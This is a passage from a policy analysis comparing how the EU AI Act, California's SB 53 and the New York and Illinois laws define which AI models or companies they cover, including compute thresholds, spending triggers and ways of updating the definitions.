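The example chatbot, which takes 4.5 × 10^25 operations to train, would go through the procedure like this:

1. The developer reserves 30,000 chips for 35 days and works out that the total will exceed 10^25. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to a recital in the Act which assumes that developers can do this.
2. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the line. Even a developer who had somehow failed to do the sum would cross it on the eighth day of training and have to give notice by about the 22nd, with nearly two weeks of training still to go.
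3. With the notice, the developer may argue that the model shouldn't be in the class.
4. The Commission considers the argument. If it finds the evidence too weak, the model stays in the class.

### Arguing a model out of the class

The third step is rather oddly worded. Under *Article 52*, the developer has to show that "exceptionally, although it meets that requirement", the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Read literally, this requires the developer to admit that the model has high-impact capabilities and argue that it is safe anyway. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, describes a simpler argument, in which the developer shows that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. That reading fits better with the idea of a presumption,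 and it would make the presumption easy to rebut for the wasteful chatbot, which is two years behind the best models.

Either argument is difficult to make because the notice may be due before the model exists, so the developer would have to predict the model's abilities from those of smaller models. Few companies about to spend $50 million on training a model will want to tell a regulator that they don't expect it to be especially capable.

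### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can also put a model into the class by its own decision, with or without an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. An annex to the Act lists factors the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The annex therefore adds a description based on popularity, which doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

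The distilled model from the last section took only 10^24 operations, but the Commission could still designate it. Its developer is supposed to notify the Commission without waiting for that. According to the summary of the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the duty to notify applies to any model that has high-impact capabilities, as well as to any that crosses the threshold. But a developer who tests a model half-heartedly may never find out that the duty applies. A developer who disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, with new evidence.

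### What the Commission has done with these powers

The threshold was still 10^25 in late 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July, but the consolidated text from later that month shows no change to the threshold. There also seems to be no public record of the Commission designating a model below the threshold or accepting a developer's argument about one above it.

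One reason may be that the governments asking for a change wanted to help their own industries. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold, and wanted developers to have a way to rebut the classification. The Act already gives developers a way to do this, so perhaps the experts found it too narrow. LexisNexis reports that the Commission's list of priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but put the criteria for systemic risk among the items that could wait. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

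The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above the line by the end of 2028. If that is right, a unit of the same size would have four or five models per person, in addition to any search for dangerous models below the line.

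### California's SB 53

California's law applies its tests in sequence. The model must be a foundation model whose training, including later stages, took more than 10^26 operations. Anybody who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a frontier developer is "large" if the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

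| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | Yes, a short one | Yes, with details of its risk assessments |
| Tell the state about critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

The law's duties are fairly light. According to the California Assembly analysis, it sets no particular safety standard. Developers must explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, which the analysis defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A large developer could lawfully publish a weak framework, but it would have to defend the framework in public and would break the law if it didn't follow it.

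The heavier duties depend on the previous year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2026 takes them on in 2027, even if it releases its most dangerous model in the meantime.

California's law makes the number of training operations part of its definition rather than the basis for a presumption. It does not cover a foundation model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model is, and no official can designate it. The law does cover a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, even if its developer shows that it performs poorly. Developers therefore have more certainty than in Europe, but the public has less protection against an unusually efficient model.

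### New York and Illinois

New York's 2025 bill, which had a $100 million cost requirement and a clause on distilled models, was rather different from California's law. The State Senate's text was concerned with "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or an AI acting largely on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

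According to the Center for Data Innovation, the amendments of March 2026 replaced much of this with California's language and removed both the cost requirement and the clause on distillation. Illinois's law, SB 315, has the same definition of a frontier model, so distilled models below 10^26 operations are now outside all three state laws.

Removing the cost requirement has the opposite effect. If computing became 10% cheaper, the price of a training run of 10^26 operations would drop from about $110 million to $99 million. The amended law would still cover the run, whereas New York's original bill would not have.

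The remaining differences between New York's law and California's are mostly procedural. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California normally allows 15 days, and it has created an office in its financial regulator to oversee them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also centre on published frameworks, according to CSIS.

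The shared wording deals with one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's worries, that states would adopt different rules for counting operations and a model would be covered in one state but not in another. But if 10^26 turns out to be the wrong threshold, three legislatures will each have to correct it.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base a law's coverage on spending rather than on the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they say a legislature could count spending on computing instead, or combine the two.

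Their main argument is that many of the risks don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might own a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge, and the danger would come from using them together. It might also run hundreds of small models as a team. A law that applies to each model separately could miss all of these risks.

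Some writers compare AI companies with banks. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because what a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous. They supervise banks themselves because a bank's failures can make a sound financial product risky overnight. An AI service seems closer to a bank's product, since its developer constantly updates it and attackers constantly probe it.

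A trigger based on the company also avoids the question of when a model is new. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and re-release models, so if a law requires a report for each new model, somebody has to decide which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in any of its systems, and report big decisions in between.

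They also think a capability trigger, unlike a spending trigger, would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

The sample wording describes companies by their spending on advanced AI research, but its definition of that research still relies on a technique and an ability. It covers work on models, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", that aims at reasoning comparable to a person's. This probably does little harm, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on such research would struggle to pretend it was doing something else.

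A company could try to split itself into several firms that each spend less than the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that such a split would be obvious with so few companies involved, and that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and employment law. California's revenue test likewise includes affiliates' revenue.

Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California, were more sceptical. Their 2025 report described generic developer-level thresholds, such as the number of employees, as generally undesirable for AI. A few hundred researchers can build one of the best models in the world, while a supermarket chain with 100,000 employees may not train any. The objection is strong against headcount, fairly strong against revenue, and much weaker against spending on AI research, which is hardly generic. SB 53 partly meets it by applying the revenue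 test only to companies that have already crossed the computing threshold.

### A small firm with a dangerous model

To see what each trigger does, suppose three companies sell general-purpose models in Europe and California. The first has 40 people, earns $20 million in revenue a year and spends $15 million on research. It makes the distilled model from the last section, which costs about $1.1 million to train and is as good at breaking into computer networks as the best models on sale. The second is a start-up with no revenue that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on research in a year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The third is an established company with $5 billion in revenue and $3 billion in research spending, whose largest model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train.

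| Company | EU rule | SB 53 | $1 billion research trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | Covered only if somebody recognises what the model can do | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up without revenue | Presumed to be covered | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Established company | Presumed to be covered | Not covered | Covered |

The last row is awkward for California, because an established company of the kind the law was written for escapes all the duties by training efficiently. Kaplan's figures for the 2026 Claude models suggest that a rich company could do this without falling far behind. The start-up is plausible too. Safe Superintelligence, which a co-founder of OpenAI set up in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling anything.

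Only the EU's rule can cover the small firm, and only if the firm's own staff, the scientific panel or the Commission finds out how capable the model is. Lowering the research trigger to $15 million would also cover the firm, but it would bring in many companies that will never build anything dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they "do not have any very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread to many cheap models. Strict limits on owning and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and would still want special rules for the largest developers, whose newest systems may pose risks nobody has seen before. That is a reasonable defence of their trigger as one part of a system of rules, but a legislature that adopted only their trigger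 would be assuming that no small firm has a dangerous model yet.

### Keeping the definition current

All these laws contain numbers or comparisons that will become outdated. Legislators have four main ways of dealing with this, which leave developers with different amounts of certainty.

| Method | Example | Who changes the definition | What a developer can know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power | The EU's 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member governments object | Today's number |
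| Scheduled review | SB 53 | The legislature, on a department's advice | The number, probably for a year or more |
| Relative threshold | "The most advanced models" | Nobody, because it moves whenever a better model appears | Very little |
| Expert designation | The EU's scientific panel and the Commission | Officials, one model at a time | The criteria, but not the result |

California's process for updating its definitions is slow. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update them. It stopped taking comments for the first report on 1 June 2026. The department can only recommend changes, which legislators would have to pass, and a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after comments closed. If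 training becomes six times more efficient each year, as estimated, the operations needed for a given level of ability would fall about seventeenfold in those 19 months.

The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. These criteria all favour keeping a count of operations. A capability test can't be applied before training, is rarely simple, and needs access that outsiders may not have. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, so far as that fits the law's purpose, so a decision in Congress might change California's threshold sooner than the state's own review does.

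A delegated power is faster in theory. Once the Commission adopts an amendment, Parliament and the member governments have three months to object, during which the operations needed would fall by just over a third. Yet the Commission has had this power since 2024 and hasn't used it on the threshold. It has to update the number only "when necessary", and it decides when that is. California's department can't change anything, but it has to report every year on whether an update is needed. A legislature could combine the two by giving an agency the power to change the number and requiring it to publish its reasons each year for changing or keeping it.

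In the United States, Congress would need to draft such a power carefully. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress could write a basic definition and let an agency issue and update a more detailed one. But in 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court also expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. If an agency relied on a vague clause to replace the 10^26 threshold with a capability test, it could easily lose in court.

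Permission to update a threshold should probably cover what the law measures as well as the number. Critics of SB 1047 complained that nobody could add other measures to its threshold as the technology changed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to plan for replacing a measure altogether. US officials did this with chip controls when they dropped link speed and began to measure density.

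A relative threshold, such as *Frontier AI Auditing*'s limit of one year behind the best model, does not need amending as models improve. But it makes a developer's legal position depend on its competitors. If a company releases a model ten months behind the best, whether that model still counts as "frontier" a few months later depends on what other companies release in the meantime, and the company can't know that when it plans its safety work.

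Of the four, only expert designation can pick out the small firm without also covering thousands of harmless ones. It depends on having enough experts and trusting them. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was also a kind of designation. The EU's version at least has published criteria and a right to ask for reassessment, though six months is a long wait for a wrongly designated company.

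### Speed, certainty and who decides

Three American analyses from 2026 differ on where a law should be flexible. The Center for Data Innovation wants a flexible definition. It sees no strong technical basis for the current computing thresholds, and cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, to write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous abilities, in consultation with the private sector.

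AEI puts the flexibility in the duties a law imposes on companies. Bailey argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If companies write their own safety frameworks, they can revise them whenever a new danger appears, without new legislation.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a similar view but put more weight on checking. They describe an evidence dilemma in which governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this by making companies disclose evidence and letting public bodies verify it. They also warn that early choices, including which companies the law covers, will shape for years how California manages these risks. Early choices have also lasted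 in nuclear inspection, where inspectors still use a plutonium figure that experts were disputing in the 1990s.

Flexible duties make an imperfect trigger more tolerable. If the wasteful chatbot's developer only has to publish a short report, covering it by mistake does little damage. But flexible duties don't help when the trigger misses a model, because that model's developer then has no duties under the law. The Center for Data Innovation has the better argument on this point, and the gap in California's law will remain until the legislature acts.

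Its proposal is weaker on democratic control. When a legislature writes a threshold of 10^26 operations into a statute, elected representatives choose the number and voters can see it. A definition that an agency keeps revising with the industry's help is harder to follow, and the companies that know the most also have the most to gain from a narrow one. These companies already write their own frameworks under the state laws, so if they also helped decide who needs one, elected representatives would have decided rather little.

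The same worry exists in Europe, even though an elected parliament approved the definition there. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that what "frontier" and "safe" mean in practice still depends partly on developers' own criteria, including when they decide to stop testing. She proposes a public list of developers' choices, so that officials can compare them without dictating them. Such a list would be useful for a test as vague as "high-impact capabilities", because two companies could otherwise apply it quite differently and both believe they had complied.

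Independent experts are also scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives safety reports, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't make the report's analysis wrong, but a law that relies on experts to designate models needs rules about who those experts have worked for and where they may work next.
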